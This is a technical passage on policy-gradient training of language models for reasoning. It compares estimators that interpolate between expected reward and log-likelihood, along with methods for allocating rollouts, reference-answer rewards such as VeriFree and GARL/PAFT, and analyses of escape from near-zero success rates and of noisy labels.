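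Losing one term matters little with 16 or more rollouts, and MaxRL's developers found that skipping all-failure groups worked better in practice. They also found that subtracting the average usually reduces noise, especially with few rollouts, although no theorem guarantees this. As with GRPO's arcsine, the stated objective is exact only if each batch of rollouts is used for a single update.

With 16 rollouts each, MaxRL favours hard problems more than GRPO does but is still far from maximum likelihood. Compared with a problem with p = 0.5, one with p = 0.01 gets about seven times the weight under MaxRL and about twice the weight under GRPO, while exact log-likelihood would give it 50 times the weight.

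### Other exponents

MaxRL is one way of turning a count of correct rollouts into an update. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, considers every estimator of the form

f(K) Σ r S,

where f can be any function of the number of correct rollouts. REINFORCE has f(K) = 1/N and MaxRL, before the baseline, has f(K) = 1/K.

All N rollouts play the same role, so the mean of this estimator is N times the mean contribution of any one of them. A rollout contributes only if it is correct, in which case K = 1 + m, where m is the number of correct rollouts among the other N − 1. Since m is independent of the chosen rollout, the mean is N E[f(1+m)] ∇p. Writing out the binomial probabilities of m gives the weight:

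w(p) = Σ N f(m+1) × C(N−1, m) p^m (1−p)^(N−1−m), for m = 0 to N − 1.

A sum of this form is called a Bernstein polynomial, which mathematicians use to approximate other functions. Davis and Recht had already found the same structure and used it to approximate a smooth target weight h′(p), by setting the difference between the advantages of correct and incorrect rollouts to h′(m/(N−1)). For sufficiently smooth targets, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The method does not cover log-likelihood directly, because its weight, 1/p, is infinite at m = 0.

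The result also implies that no rule based only on K can follow the log-likelihood gradient exactly with a fixed number of rollouts. Any such rule gives a polynomial in p, which is finite at p = 0 (where this one equals N f(1)), while 1/p grows without bound as p approaches 0.

Zheng extends MaxRL's truncation to the whole power family and allows exponents above 1. The target weight p^(−q) has the series

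p^(−q) = 1 + q(1−p) + (q(q+1)/2)(1−p)² + …

Zheng keeps the first N terms. At q = 0 every term after the first vanishes, which leaves expected reward, and at q = 1 every coefficient is 1, which gives MaxRL. The estimator multiplies the reward of each correct rollout by

β = Γ(N+q) Γ(K) / (Γ(N) Γ(K+q)),

and then averages reward × score function over all N rollouts. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractional numbers: Γ(n) = (n−1)! when n is a positive whole number. With this β, the estimate is exactly unbiased for the truncated objective.

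Zheng's formula is simple when q is a whole number, giving N/K at q = 1 and N(N+1)/(K(K+1)) at q = 2. Inserting the observed success rate into p^(−q) would give (N/K)^q, which matches the formula only at q = 0 and q = 1. At q = 2, with one success in eight rollouts, this gives 64, while Zheng's formula gives 36.

To see what the optimiser actually receives, Zheng rewrites the estimate as the average score function of the correct rollouts multiplied by an update scale,

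α = (K/N) β = Γ(N+q) Γ(K+1) / (Γ(N+1) Γ(K+q)).

For eight rollouts, the update scale is:

| Correct rollouts | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.39 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When q is below 1, groups with fewer successes produce smaller updates. At q = 1, which corresponds to log-likelihood, the number of successes does not affect the scale of the update. When q is above 1, groups with fewer successes produce larger updates. Log-likelihood separates these two cases, but that alone does not make q = 1 the best exponent.

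Large update scales make the estimate noisier. Zheng splits the estimator's variance into two parts, one from the random number of successes and one from differences between correct rollouts. Both grow with the square of the update scale. With one success in eight, the second part is about 20 times (4.5²) as large at q = 2 as at q = 1. The large scale also applies when the estimate is least reliable, because only one correct rollout contributes to it. Zheng therefore chooses the exponent by weighing this noise against the expected improvement in the metric of interest.

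A small number of rollouts limits the weight for every exponent above zero. With N = 8 and q = 0.5, the weight at p = 0.01 is about 3.1, while the full power weight is 10.

### Groups with no success

The truncation reflects a shortage of information. With MaxRL, the mean update for a problem is ∇log p multiplied by the chance of at least one success in the group, and the practical algorithm's mean update is slightly smaller. Hard problems get too little weight because most of their groups contain no success and so contribute nothing.

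*Explorer-Zero* (2026) gives the number of rollouts needed to keep the chance of an all-failure group below a threshold δ:

N ≥ log δ / log(1−p).

For a 5% threshold, this is 299 rollouts at p = 0.01 and 2,995 at p = 0.001. It is about 3/p when p is small.

Making the surviving updates larger is a poor substitute. If we knew p, we could divide MaxRL's estimate by the factor that shrinks it, which for the practical algorithm is 1 − (1−p)^(N−1). *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this corrects the mean but leaves just as many groups without a signal. It also divides the variance by the square of the factor. At p = 0.01 with 16 rollouts, the factor is 0.14, so the variance would be about 51 times as large.

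All-failure groups still show which answers are wrong. Zheng's version of the baseline gives every rollout in such a group an advantage of −1, which lowers the probability of the sampled failures. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that, on average, lowering their probability in an all-failure group of N rollouts moves the parameters in the direction that raises pass@N. This agrees with the MaxRL series, where skipping these groups loses the term (1/N) ∇pass@N.

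The signal is nevertheless weak. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of 1,000 answers, only one of which is correct, and adjusts each answer's probability separately. After 16 different wrong answers, the update lowers the probabilities of those 16 and raises the other 984 equally, although 983 of them are also wrong. A single correct rollout, by contrast, identifies the answer whose probability should rise.

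### Sampling until something succeeds

The direct remedy for a lack of correct rollouts is to sample more on problems where they are rare. Rejection sampling does this without an estimate of p by drawing rollouts until B are correct, and it follows the log-likelihood gradient exactly. It needs B/p rollouts on average, so a problem with p = 0.01 gets 50 times as many as one with p = 0.5. The limit on fixed-size groups does not apply because the number of rollouts varies.

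It never finishes on a problem that the model cannot solve, so in practice it needs a cap. Suppose we stop at the first success or after 16 attempts. The mean update is then the same as that of MaxRL with T = 16, because the chance of finding a success within 16 attempts is the same. The average number of rollouts is

(1 − (1−p)^16) / p,

which is also the MaxRL weight. It is 14.9 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5, so each unit of weight costs one rollout. Compared with always drawing 16, this saves rollouts on easy problems but makes their updates noisier, since each one uses a single success.

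Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a family of training methods in *Reinforce-Ada*. They observe that an objective's weight can come from the gradient, the number of rollouts, or both. To obtain a weight of 1/p, one can sample every problem equally and multiply its gradient by 1/p, or sample each problem in proportion to 1/p and leave the gradient unchanged. Multiplying the gradient alone fails on hard problems because there is no gradient to multiply when no rollout succeeds.

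Sampling in proportion to 1/p can leave too few rollouts for easier problems. If 48 rollouts are split between two problems with p = 0.25 and p = 0.01, the easier one gets 2 and the harder one gets 46. Xiong and colleagues prefer to sample in proportion to 1/√p and multiply the gradient by the remaining 1/√p. The two problems then get 8 and 40 rollouts, and their gradients get weights of 2 and 10. The harder problem's overall weight is still 25 times the easier one's, as log-likelihood requires.

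This rule needs an estimate of p before sampling begins. Xiong and colleagues train a small network to predict p, or keep a running count of successes from earlier passes through the data. They don't use a few trial rollouts because these would usually all fail on a hard problem, giving an estimate of zero. The running count gives recent results more weight because the model keeps changing. It also starts with some imaginary successes and failures, so the estimate never reaches zero and the method never permanently drops a problem.

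A second version of Reinforce-Ada needs no advance estimate. It samples in rounds and stops sampling a problem once it has enough correct rollouts, or enough of both correct and incorrect ones, or has reached a cap. Requiring both kinds also directs extra rollouts to problems that the model almost always solves, because failures there are rare. In the main experiments the cap was 32 rollouts, but each update used only four of them, half correct and half incorrect where possible, so the update itself took the same compute as in GRPO with four rollouts. The success rate p̂ comes from all the rollouts.

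Choosing equal numbers changes the objective in a way that the paper's derivation overlooks. Correct rollouts from a hard problem are overrepresented among the four, so the problem has extra weight before any explicit weighting. With the stated advantage, r − p̂, the mean update is approximately

½ ((1−p)/p + p/(1−p)) ∇p.

At p = 0.1 this weight is 4.6. Xiong and colleagues then multiply by 1/p̂ to recover the log-likelihood objective, which would raise the weight to about 46, when the target is 1/p = 10. Their pseudocode for this version omits the multiplication. Without it, the weight is roughly 1/(2p) for hard problems, which is proportional to the target, but the weight rises again as p approaches 1, as GRPO's does.

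DAPO, another algorithm for RLVR, discards uninformative groups and draws new problems until the batch is full. Xiong and colleagues object that this uses extra rollouts but still leaves hard problems out of the update. With 16 rollouts, DAPO would usually discard a problem with p = 0.01 and replace it with one of moderate difficulty.

### Equalising the loss across problems

SERA keeps MaxRL's advantages and changes only the number of rollouts for each problem. It starts from the factor 1 − (1−p)^(N−1), by which practical MaxRL shrinks the log-likelihood gradient. With N = 16 rollouts per problem, this factor is almost 1 at p = 0.5, 0.79 at p = 0.1 and 0.14 at p = 0.01. These differences change the balance between problems, and the learning rate cannot correct them because it scales every problem's gradient equally.

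Chen and colleagues therefore choose the numbers of rollouts that make the smallest factor as large as possible within a fixed total. If one problem has a higher factor than another, moving some of its rollouts to the other raises the minimum. At the optimum, all the factors must be equal. Setting 1 − (1−p)^(N−1) to the same value for every problem and solving for N gives

N = 1 + c / (−log(1−p)),

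where the total budget determines the constant c. For small p, −log(1−p) is close to p, so the number of rollouts beyond the first is roughly proportional to 1/p.

Here is the rule applied to the same three problems, with a total of 48 rollouts.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Resulting factor | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| SERA's rule | 1.6 | 4.9 | 41.5 |
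| Resulting factor | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rounded | 2 | 5 | 41 |
| Resulting factor | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The rule more than doubles the factor for the hardest problem, which now gets 85% of the rollouts, but it shrinks the gradients of the other two problems.

If a program averages the loss over all the rollouts in a batch, a problem with 41 rollouts has about 20 times the influence of a problem with two. SERA cancels this difference by multiplying each advantage by the average number of rollouts per problem and dividing by the problem's own number. In the example, this multiplies the advantages by 8 for the easiest problem and by 0.39 for the hardest. Reinforce-Ada's version with advance estimates keeps the extra influence because the larger number of rollouts is meant to supply part of the weight.

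A few nearly impossible problems could use up most of the budget, so SERA sets a minimum and a maximum number of rollouts per problem. It also drops problems that are unlikely to produce both correct and incorrect rollouts, and gives their share to the rest. At p = 0.001, even 64 rollouts would produce a mixed group only 6% of the time. SERA therefore approximates the log-likelihood gradient only for the problems it keeps. Like Reinforce-Ada, it estimates p from earlier passes through the data, and it allocates rollouts equally until every problem in a batch has an estimate.

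These methods make better use of rollouts when there are enough to find some successes, but they cannot help much when successes are practically absent. In Lin and Ie's experiment without task instructions, p was at most 10^−8 for every problem in the first batch, so a 95% chance of getting a correct rollout would have required at least 300 million attempts per problem.

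## Estimating the gradient from reference answers and hidden reasoning

A verifier gives every failed rollout the same reward of 0, whether the model nearly reached the right answer or wrote nonsense. Training data that include the correct answer allow a finer signal. After the model writes a rationale, the training program appends the reference answer and computes the probability the model assigns to that answer, given the rationale. This needs no verifier, and the signal is never exactly zero because a language model gives every token some probability.

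### Scoring a rationale by the answer it predicts

Let w = π(a | x, z) be the probability of the reference answer a after a rationale z. By the definition of p, the average of w over the model's own rationales is p. Computing w is fast because the model can process all the tokens of a known answer at once instead of generating them one by one.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced VeriFree, a method that uses w as the reward. Differentiating the sum for p and applying the identity behind REINFORCE gives

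∇p = E[w (∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a | x, z))].

The first term is a REINFORCE update on the rationale, with w as its reward. The second is an SFT step on the reference answer, also weighted by w. Together they follow the expected-reward gradient, so VeriFree belongs at q = 0.

The estimate is less noisy than one from a verifier. If a rationale leads to the answer 30% of the time, a verifier returns 1 for 30% of the sampled answers and 0 for the rest, while w is 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing the randomness of sampling answers cannot increase the variance of the gradient estimate.

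The match with expected reward holds only if a single string counts as correct. If the reference is 8/5 and the model writes 1.6, a good verifier accepts the answer, but w does not count it. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens, which leave little room for rephrasing. When they added sets of equivalent answers to a maths dataset, accuracy improved only slightly.

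They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a separate language model acted as verifier. For the two smaller models, the methods scored within half a percentage point of each other. The comparison is imperfect because the verifier's reward also penalised bad formatting and answers of the wrong length.

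### Two estimators for the power family

Lin and Ie extend this approach to every exponent q from 0 to 1. The family's gradient can be written as p^(−q) ∇p or as p^(1−q) ∇log p, and each form gives an estimator. Both estimators start by sampling M rationales from the model and computing their answer probabilities w₁ to w_M, whose average w̄ estimates p. Let S be the score function ∇log π(z, a | x) of a rationale z followed by the reference answer a.

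Gradient-Amplified RL (GARL) estimates ∇p as VeriFree does and divides by w̄^q:

(1/M) Σ w S / w̄^q.

Posterior-Attenuated Fine-Tuning (PAFT) starts from ∇log p, which is

∇log p = Σ ∇π(z, a | x) / p = Σ (π(z, a | x) / p) S.

The fraction π(z, a | x) / p is the posterior probability of the rationale given the answer, so ∇log p is the average of S over the posterior. PAFT approximates sampling from the posterior by drawing rationales from the pool with replacement, with probability proportional to w. It then averages the SFT steps for the drawn rationales, each paired with the reference answer, and multiplies the average by w̄^(1−q).

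Suppose four sampled rationales have answer probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, which average 0.25. At q = 0.5, GARL divides by 0.25^0.5, which is 0.5, and PAFT multiplies by the same number.

| w | GARL's weight on S | Chance of each PAFT draw | PAFT's average weight on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 30% | 0.15 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 8% | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.01 |

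The weights add up to w̄^(1−q), which is 0.5 here. Their sum would be 0.25 at q = 0 and 1 at q = 1, but the split between the four rationales would be the same.

If we sampled one answer after each of these rationales, a verifier would find none correct 25% of the time. MaxRL would then skip the problem, whereas GARL and PAFT always produce an update. If every w were 0 or 1 and at least one were 1, GARL at q = 1 would equal MaxRL's average over correct rollouts, before subtracting the baseline.

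GARL also subtracts a baseline from the rationale part of the update to reduce noise. For each rationale, the baseline is the average w of the others, raised to the power 1 − q. In the example, the weights on the four rationales' score functions become 0.21, 0.03, −0.10 and −0.13. GARL thus directly lowers the probability of the two weakest rationales, which PAFT cannot do because its weights are never negative.

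### Bias and variance

The numerator of GARL's estimate and w̄ are each right on average, but the estimate as a whole is not, because the same rationales are used to compute both and dividing by w̄^q is nonlinear.

In the earlier example, two equally likely rationales lead to the answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so at q = 1 the better rationale should receive 90% of the weight. With one sample, w divided by w̄ is always 1, so each rationale receives 50% on average and the model does not learn which is better. The better rationale's average share rises to 70% with two samples, 83% with four and 88% with eight.

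Lin and Ie expand the ratio around the true p and find a bias of order q/(M p^q), assuming that the score functions are bounded. The bias vanishes at q = 0, where nothing is divided, and shrinks in proportion to 1/M. Under the same assumption, the gradient is at most of order p^(1−q), so the bias can be judged by the ratio of these two orders, q/(M p). With 32 rationales and q = 0.75, this ratio is about 0.05 at p = 0.5 and 2.3 at p = 0.01, so the bias could exceed the gradient on hard problems. It need not be that large, because it depends on how much w varies. If all rationales predicted the answer equally well, w̄ would equal p and there would be no bias.

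PAFT has the same bias. Its update from a given pool of rationales, averaged over its random draws, equals GARL's update without the baseline, as the table shows, and the baseline does not change GARL's mean update. The draws add variance. With four draws, the weight on the best rationale in the example still averages 0.30 but has a standard deviation of 0.12, and the weakest rationale is missing from 92% of updates.

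The resampling trick is older than PAFT. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015) used it in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* to reduce computation. They scored many samples, chose one with probability proportional to its weight, and backpropagated through only that one. They found that the reduction in computation justified the extra noise.

### Stability in training

Lin and Ie compared the two estimators on Qwen 3 0.6B, with 32 rationales per problem and prompts that explained the task and answer format. FinQA questions require calculations from financial reports, while HotPotQA and MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs. The table gives the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly by majority vote over 16 samples, using the checkpoint that did best on validation data. GRPO's exact-match reward requires the same string that GARL and PAFT score. Its flexible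 reward accepts any response whose final answer matches. The GARL and PAFT figures come from single runs.

| | FinQA | HotPotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 | 22.2 | 8.9 |
| GRPO, exact-match reward | 24.8 | 51.6 | 23.4 |
| GRPO, flexible reward | 37.1 | 55.4 | 34.0 |
| GARL, q = 0 | 38.3 | 21.6 | 9.1 |
| GARL, q = 0.25 | 38.7 | 22.9 | 24.3 |
| GARL, q = 0.75 | 37.6 | 46.8 | 19.7 |
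| PAFT, q = 0.25 | 26.6 | 47.0 | 9.0 |
| PAFT, q = 0.75 | 28.6 | 47.9 | 17.5 |

GARL's figures for HotPotQA and MuSiQue at q above zero come from the best checkpoint, after which training broke down. On MuSiQue, validation accuracy fell from its peak to exactly zero within 50 steps. In the failures that Lin and Ie could inspect, responses grew to the length limit and the gradient vanished, in some cases after a sharp spike. PAFT at q = 0.75 lost 30% of its peak accuracy on HotPotQA and 41% on MuSiQue but stayed well above zero. On FinQA, however, GARL was stable at every exponent tested, while PAFT lost up to 20% of its peak accuracy.

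At q = 0.75, lowering the learning rate to a fifth kept GARL from collapsing for two passes through the data, in three runs on each dataset. Average scores were 48.5% on HotPotQA and 23.0% on MuSiQue. When training continued for four passes, both HotPotQA runs collapsed near the end. GRPO with the exact-match reward hardly learned at this rate. In 260 of its 282 training steps on HotPotQA, no rollout matched the reference, so the gradient was zero.

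PAFT's decline seems to come from the reward, because a rationale that states the answer has a high w whether or not the reasoning supports it. On HotPotQA, the median rationale grew from 310 tokens to about 2,800, and the average number of mentions of the correct answer per rationale rose from 4 to 50. Setting w to zero for rationales that hit the length limit prevented the late decline but did not raise the peak. When Lin and Ie trained only the rationale and not the answer after it, the rationales shrank to a one-line guess and accuracy fell almost to zero.

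They did not try PAFT with p close to zero, arguing that the factor p^(1−q) would suppress its gradient. But they also prove that GARL's gradient has the same mean, so this factor cannot explain why one method would work and the other fail. A better reason, which they also mention, is that one or two rationales may dominate the draws.

### Where earlier methods belong

Lin and Ie place several older methods at the ends of their family of training objectives. The methods' own papers support some of these placements better than others.

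The importance-weighted autoencoder of Burda and colleagues maximises a lower bound on a log-likelihood with hidden variables. For rationales drawn from the model, this bound is E[log w̄]. In the example of two rationales with w of 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is −1.20 with one sample, −0.95 with two and −0.80 with four, while log p is −0.69. Tang and colleagues use the one-sample bound. Burda and colleagues prove that adding samples never loosens the bound.

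Its gradient has the same form as GARL's at q = 1 if we hold the distribution that proposes the rationales fixed. In GARL that distribution is the model itself, which changes with every update, so the full gradient of the bound has another term, which GARL omits. Burda and colleagues, who worked with continuous hidden variables, trained a separate network to propose them and differentiated through its random draws.

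Zhou and colleagues object to the one-sample bound because it trains the model on the reference answer with full weight after every rationale. If a rationale ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the answer is 6, the model still learns to write 6. They suspect that this encourages answers that do not follow from the reasoning. The objection applies less to the exact likelihood gradient, which splits the weight within a problem in proportion to w, as VeriFree does. But at q = 1 the weights always sum to 1, so if every sampled rationale is bad, the least bad one still gets most of the weight.

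TRICE, from *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023), belongs at q = 1 because its stated objective is the average of log p. It mostly treats w as 0 or 1, by reading the answer directly from the end of the rationale. TRICE stores one rationale for each problem. At each step the model writes a new one. If the new rationale is correct, it replaces the stored one. The model then trains on the stored rationale if it is correct. Once a correct rationale is stored, a problem with p = 0.01 contributes as much as one with p = 0.5. However, this introduces bias, because the problem with p = 0.01 gets a new correct rationale only about once in 100 attempts, so the stored one may reflect a much older version of the model.

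Phan and colleagues had also tried importance weights, using a second model that was given the answer and proposed rationales. The weights favoured short rationales, and sometimes training ended with empty ones. In other runs the second model wrote rationales as if it had not been given the answer, then added the answer at the end. GARL and PAFT avoid the bias towards short rationales because their rationales come from the model itself and the weights contain no ratio between two models.

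The placement of STaR at q = 1 is doubtful. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a model writes one rationale for each problem, trains on the rationales that reach the correct answer, and repeats the process. The paper derives this loop as an approximation to the policy gradient on expected reward, which is the q = 0 case. Phan and colleagues agree, and argue that this is why STaR neglects hard problems.

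STaR also has a second step for problems the model fails. The model sees the correct answer as a hint, writes a new rationale, and is trained on it as if there had been no hint. If this always worked, every problem would contribute one rationale regardless of p, which resembles the equal weighting of q = 1. Even then, the rationales would not come from the right distribution, because the hint changes what the model writes and STaR always takes the most probable next token instead of sampling. STaR therefore has no exact exponent, but its basic loop is closer to q = 0, and successful hints move it towards q = 1.

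Phan and colleagues compared the methods using the language model PaLM 2-M, training only a set of vectors placed before the prompt. On grade-school maths problems, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR 53.5%. TRICE had found a correct rationale for 98.8% of the training problems, compared with 80.2% for STaR. This difference fits the argument about neglected problems, but STaR also trained repeatedly on the same rationales and appeared to memorise them. Simple rejection sampling, another approximation to the likelihood gradient, scored higher than both on the maths problems, at 77.9%. On 27 other reasoning tasks, TRICE scored highest, at 72.8%, followed by rejection sampling at 64.6% and STaR at 62.0%.

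### Why SFT on worked solutions is not the likelihood endpoint

SFT on annotated rationales maximises an evidence lower bound on log p, not log p itself. To find the size of the gap, write the probability of a rationale and its answer as p times the posterior probability of the rationale:

π(z, a | x) = p × π(z | x, a).

Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the annotators' distribution A gives the SFT loss:

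E[−log π(z, a | x)] = −log p + E[−log π(z | x, a)]

= −log p + KL(A‖posterior) + H(A).

The second line splits the last average into a KL divergence and the entropy of A, which does not depend on the model. Both are nonnegative, so the SFT loss is at least −log p, the loss at q = 1. The two losses have the same gradient when the annotators' rationales follow the model's own posterior, which makes the KL divergence zero.

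The model from the beginning shows how far apart the losses can be. It reaches an answer by one approach with probability 0.24 and by another with probability 0.07, so p = 0.31. If the annotators always use the second approach, the SFT loss is −log 0.07, or 2.66. Of this, 1.17 is −log p and 1.49 is the KL gap. If an update then changes the two probabilities to 0.10 and 0.15, the SFT loss falls to 1.90, but the model gets worse at the task because p drops to 0.25.

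Lin and Ie describe the usual training pipeline, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, as a switch from q = 1 to q = 0. This description needs qualifying, because SFT matches q = 1 only to the extent that the gap is small. PAFT at q = 1 closes the gap by replacing the annotators with the model's approximate posterior and updating that posterior at every step, as in expectation-maximisation.

In the experiments of Phan and colleagues, training on human-written rationales for the grade-school maths problems gave 58.6% accuracy, well below TRICE's 74.7%. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning puts too much weight on style, because specifying the wording of an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself.

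### Answers too long to match exactly

For a long answer, w is tiny because it is the product of many token probabilities. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, w is about 0.00003. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, therefore consider other ways of combining the token probabilities into a reward. The product gives VeriFree, the sum of logarithms gives the method of Tang and colleagues, and the plain average gives RLPR, an earlier method.

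Averaging the token probabilities can reward a model for not reasoning. Suppose an answer has three easy tokens and one hard one. With no rationale, the model gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.1, which average about 0.77. With a useful rationale, it gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, which average about 0.73.

| Reward | No rationale | Useful rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.10 | 0.26 |
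| Plain average | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Geometric mean | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Sum weighted towards hard tokens | 4.0 | 7.4 |

The last row divides each probability by its value without a rationale and sums the results. Only the plain average favours the empty rationale, and Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse they saw in training to this bias. They trained Llama and Mistral models on 200,000 general question-and-answer pairs and report that their own rewards, based on geometric means and weighted sums, outperformed SFT and the three earlier methods.

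The product is the only one of these rewards whose average is p. If every rationale predicted a T-token answer equally well, the average geometric-mean reward would be p^(1/T), which is the power-family objective with q = 1 − 1/T, up to constants. For a four-token answer, q = 0.75. When rationales differ, the geometric mean also makes their weights more even, much as the meritocratic rule of Guu and colleagues does. Wang and colleagues then subtract the reward for an empty rationale, set negative results to zero and standardise within each group as GRPO does, so the final objective is no longer a simple function of p.

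Exact matching makes even less sense for a poem, where many good answers share almost no wording with the reference. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, begin with the same log-likelihood of expert answers but do not estimate the sum over rationales. They learn a reward function r instead, using the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) exp(r(a)/β) / Z. The gradient of log π*(a | x) with respect to the reward function's parameters is

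(1/β) (∇r(a) − E[∇r(a′)]),

where a is the expert's answer and the average is over answers a′ from π*. Maximising likelihood therefore means raising the reward of expert answers and lowering that of the model's answers. The algorithm alternates between this step and ordinary reinforcement learning on the current reward, which keeps the model close to π*.

In the first version, a critic (a language model that reasons before it decides) labelled a single answer as the expert's or the model's. As the model improved, the critic ended up guessing, and training became unstable. In the final version, called RARO, the critic sees one answer of each kind and picks the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns a reward when the critic picks its answer, and a fixed fraction of that reward for a tie. The likelihood argument justifies the first version, provided the model reaches π*. It does not cover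 the paired comparisons and ties, which Cai and colleagues introduced to stabilise training.

RARO beat the best verifier-free baseline by 13.7 percentage points on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24, and by 8.2 points on a set of harder maths problems. On Countdown, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with a verifier. In poetry writing, where GPT-5 was the judge, its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher than the best baseline's.

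## Leaving a near-zero success rate, and fitting wrong labels

A reference answer provides a training signal for every rationale, but that signal can be too small to learn from. At p = 10^−9, the gradient of p is a billionth of the gradient of log p. The exponent q affects both how long a model stays at such a low p and how quickly it learns wrong labels. Lin and Ie derived both effects and tested them on three question-answering datasets.

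### How fast p grows

Consider a single problem, and suppose that training follows the gradient continuously instead of in separate steps. Mathematicians call this gradient flow. With exponent q, the parameters move at the rate

dθ/dt = p^(−q) ∇p.

Write s for ∇log p, so that ∇p = p s. By the chain rule, the success probability then grows at the rate

dp/dt = ∇p · dθ/dt = p^(−q) ‖∇p‖² = p^(2−q) ‖s‖²,

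where ‖s‖ is the length of s. At q = 0, a small p slows learning twice: the parameters move slowly because the gradient is small, and each movement changes p only slightly. Raising q to 1 removes the first of these effects.

If ‖s‖ stays at 1, integrating gives the time T that p takes to rise from a starting value p₀ to 0.5:

T = (p₀^(−(1−q)) − 2^(1−q)) / (1−q) for q below 1,

T = log(0.5/p₀) for q = 1.

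When p₀ is small, T is about 1/p₀ at q = 0 and grows only as log(1/p₀) at q = 1.

| Exponent q | p₀ = 10^−6 | p₀ = 10^−9 | p₀ = 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10^9 | 10^12 |
| 0.5 | 1,997 | 63,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 122 | 707 | 3,995 |
| 0.85 | 46 | 142 | 413 |
| 1 | 13 | 20 | 27 |

At q = 1, every doubling of p takes 0.69 time units. At q = 0, the first doubling, from one in a million to two in a million, takes 500,000 units, which is half the total.

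A fixed training budget therefore sets a minimum q, which rises as the initial success rate falls. With 1,000 units, q = 0.75 is enough for a problem that starts at a success rate of 10^−9, but one that starts at 10^−12 needs a q closer to 0.85.

### What the escape times assume

Low exponents are slow whenever ‖s‖ has an upper limit, but high exponents are guaranteed to be fast only if ‖s‖ also stays above some positive value. In the one-parameter logistic model, where ‖s‖ = 1 − p, both conditions hold up to p = 0.5. Going from p = one in a million to p = 0.5 then takes about 1,000,027, 124 and 15 units of time at q = 0, 0.75 and 1, close to the times in the table. Once p is near 1, the exponent hardly matters, because p^(−q) is close to 1 for every q.

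Lin and Ie prove that training on many problems in discrete steps, as is done in practice, cannot bring the escape time far below its lower limit. Other problems cannot help much when their own gradients are tiny too, so no problem reaches a success rate of 0.5 sooner than the limit for the easiest one. With sufficiently small minibatch steps, the time is at least half that limit. The fast escape at high q has no such guarantee, because problems with conflicting gradients can slow each other down. The proofs also use exact gradients, whereas practical training estimates them from a few samples.

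Lin and Ie also used a different optimiser, a version of Adam, which cancels most of the amplification that all problems share, so the difference in practice should be smaller than the table shows. Low exponents can still fail. One possible reason is that Adam adds a small constant, usually 10^−8, to the number it divides by, so gradients far below that constant stay tiny after the division. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of the relative weighting of problems, which Adam preserves.

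### The same amplification for wrong answers

The factor p^(−q) depends on how unlikely the supplied answer is, and it is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. Lin and Ie analyse a question whose label is wrong with probability ε each time it appears. The model chooses between the right and wrong answers with a logistic function, and u is its probability of choosing the wrong one. Under gradient flow,

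du/dt = (ε u^(−q) − (1−ε)(1−u)^(−q)) u² (1−u)².

When u is small and q is above zero, the first term in the brackets dominates and u grows at a rate of about ε u^(2−q), which is the earlier growth law multiplied by ε. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the model starts with a one-in-a-million chance of giving the wrong answer. That chance reaches 1% after about 46 time units at q = 1 and about 570 at q = 0.75. It eventually settles at 20% for q = 1 and 14% for q = 0.75, the values given by the escort distribution. At q = 0 it falls towards zero, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

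Most datasets give only one answer per question, so a wrong label isn't offset by correct labels for the same question. Gradient flow on that question alone would raise the probability of the wrong answer at every exponent q, including zero. But q determines how strongly the wrong label affects the parameters that other questions share. Each question's gradient is p^(1−q) ∇log p. If a wrong answer has p = 10^−6, a correct one has p = 0.5, and ∇log p has the same length for both, then the wrong answer's gradient is the same size as the correct one's at q = 1, 27 times smaller at q = 0.75, and 500,000 times smaller at q = 0.

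This protection depends on the model rarely giving the wrong answer. If the model gives a plausible wrong answer 30% of the time, that answer's pull at q = 0 is still 60% of the correct answer's.

### Training without prompts

To create a cold start, Lin and Ie removed the task descriptions and formatting instructions from the inputs, leaving only the question and its accompanying documents. The reference was the correct answer inside a particular pair of tags, so the model had to learn the answer format as well as the task. They trained it for two passes through about 6,000 problems from FinQA, 9,000 from HotPotQA or 10,000 from MuSiQue.

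GRPO scored exactly zero on all three datasets with all three models. GARL, which amplifies the expected-reward gradient, also scored zero when its exponent was too low.

| Model and dataset | Exponents that scored zero | Exponents that learned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, all three | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.75, 1 |
| Qwen 3 8B, all three | 0, 0.75 | 0.85, 1 |
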